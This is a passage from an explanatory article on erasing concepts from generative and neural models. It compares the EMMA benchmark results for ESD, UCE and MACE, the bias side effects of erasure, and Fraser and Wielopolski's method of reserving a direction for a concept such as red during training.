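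Gradient ascent and the task vector also left the old pattern almost intact in the small networks. The two results are compatible, because Lu and colleagues changed the model's input or its starting point, whereas Kodama and colleagues trained the network further. An edit may block every input a search tries and still be easy to reverse by changing the weights.

People can recover an erased concept without an automated search. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark with 206 concepts, includes prompts that describe a concept without naming it. One prompt for "dog" describes a loyal companion with a wagging tail, eager for a walk. The table gives the results for everyday objects, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two columns show how often the erased object appeared, and the other two show how often the model could still draw other objects.

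| Method | Named in the prompt | Long description | Random other objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE almost completely removed objects that the prompt named, but a long description of an object still produced it 29.5% of the time. The figure for the unedited model was 76.8%, so the edit had weakened more than the link with the name. All three methods also damaged similar objects more than random ones. Models with "bicycle" erased, for example, had trouble with motorbikes. A gender edit designed around names and pronouns could likewise miss a CV that mentions a women's football team and damage words that merely resemble its targets.

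Wei and colleagues also checked whether erasing a concept changes how a model depicts people. They compared pictures of "a person" with pictures of "a man" and "a woman", and defined gender bias as the average similarity to the pictures of a man minus the average similarity to the pictures of a woman. A positive score means the model's default person looks more like a man. The unedited model scored 0.005. The score rose with ESD for all five kinds of concept tested (objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and unsafe content). For objects, it rose to 0.014.

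A similar measure for ethnicity gave mixed results. After UCE had erased objects, the model's default person moved further from pictures of Black people (from 0.031 to 0.039) and Asian people (from 0.021 to 0.027). Wei and colleagues write that ESD also consistently increased ethnic bias, but their figures don't show this. One method, FMN, reduced both kinds of bias, although it started from a different and more biased model. All these differences are small, and the scores don't measure how many pictures changed. But they are a reason to check how a model treats gender after any erasure, even of a concept unrelated to people.

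### Reserving a place for the concept

All of these methods have to find a concept wherever training happened to put it. The alternative is to choose its place before training. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this with red as the concept to delete. Their very small networks turn the red, green and blue values of a colour into four or five other numbers, then reconstruct the colour from them.

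The network scales the vector z of these four or five numbers to length 1. For a few examples labelled "red", training adds the penalty

1 − z·v

where v is the direction reserved for red, in this case the first coordinate. The penalty is 0 if z points along v, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 1 if they are at right angles. Another penalty keeps different colours from crowding together. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to put red in its place, because similar colours followed the labelled ones.

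Projecting out the reserved direction while the network ran raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left the other test colours unchanged. An output of plain middle grey would give an error of 0.25, so the network had lost red almost entirely. Fraser and Wielopolski found it harder to delete red permanently. When they set the weights for that coordinate to zero, the error rose by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, the opposite colour, which had come to depend on the same coordinate.

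They therefore trained a second kind of network with penalties that push all colours away from the reserved coordinate, while the labelled examples pull red towards it. Deleting the coordinate then raised the error for red by 0.34, about what random colours would give, and did not affect cyan or any other test colour. These figures come from the best of 60 training runs. The other runs also put red in the intended place, but they varied considerably in how cleanly the deletion singled out red.

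Confining a concept during training requires someone to choose it beforehand. An employer who downloads a finished language model cannot use the method, and reserving a direction for gender does not help a developer if the problem turns out to be age. Labels are also harder to get for gender than for the colour red. If most of the labelled texts about women are about nurses, the reserved direction may also encode nursing.

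Fraser and Wielopolski have not tested transformers, and they leave open whether a concept would stay in its place in one, since the residual stream lets information bypass any one layer. Training also rewards a language model for predicting "she" after "my sister said that", so if the reserved coordinate is not available where the model needs it, the model can learn to encode gender in other directions.
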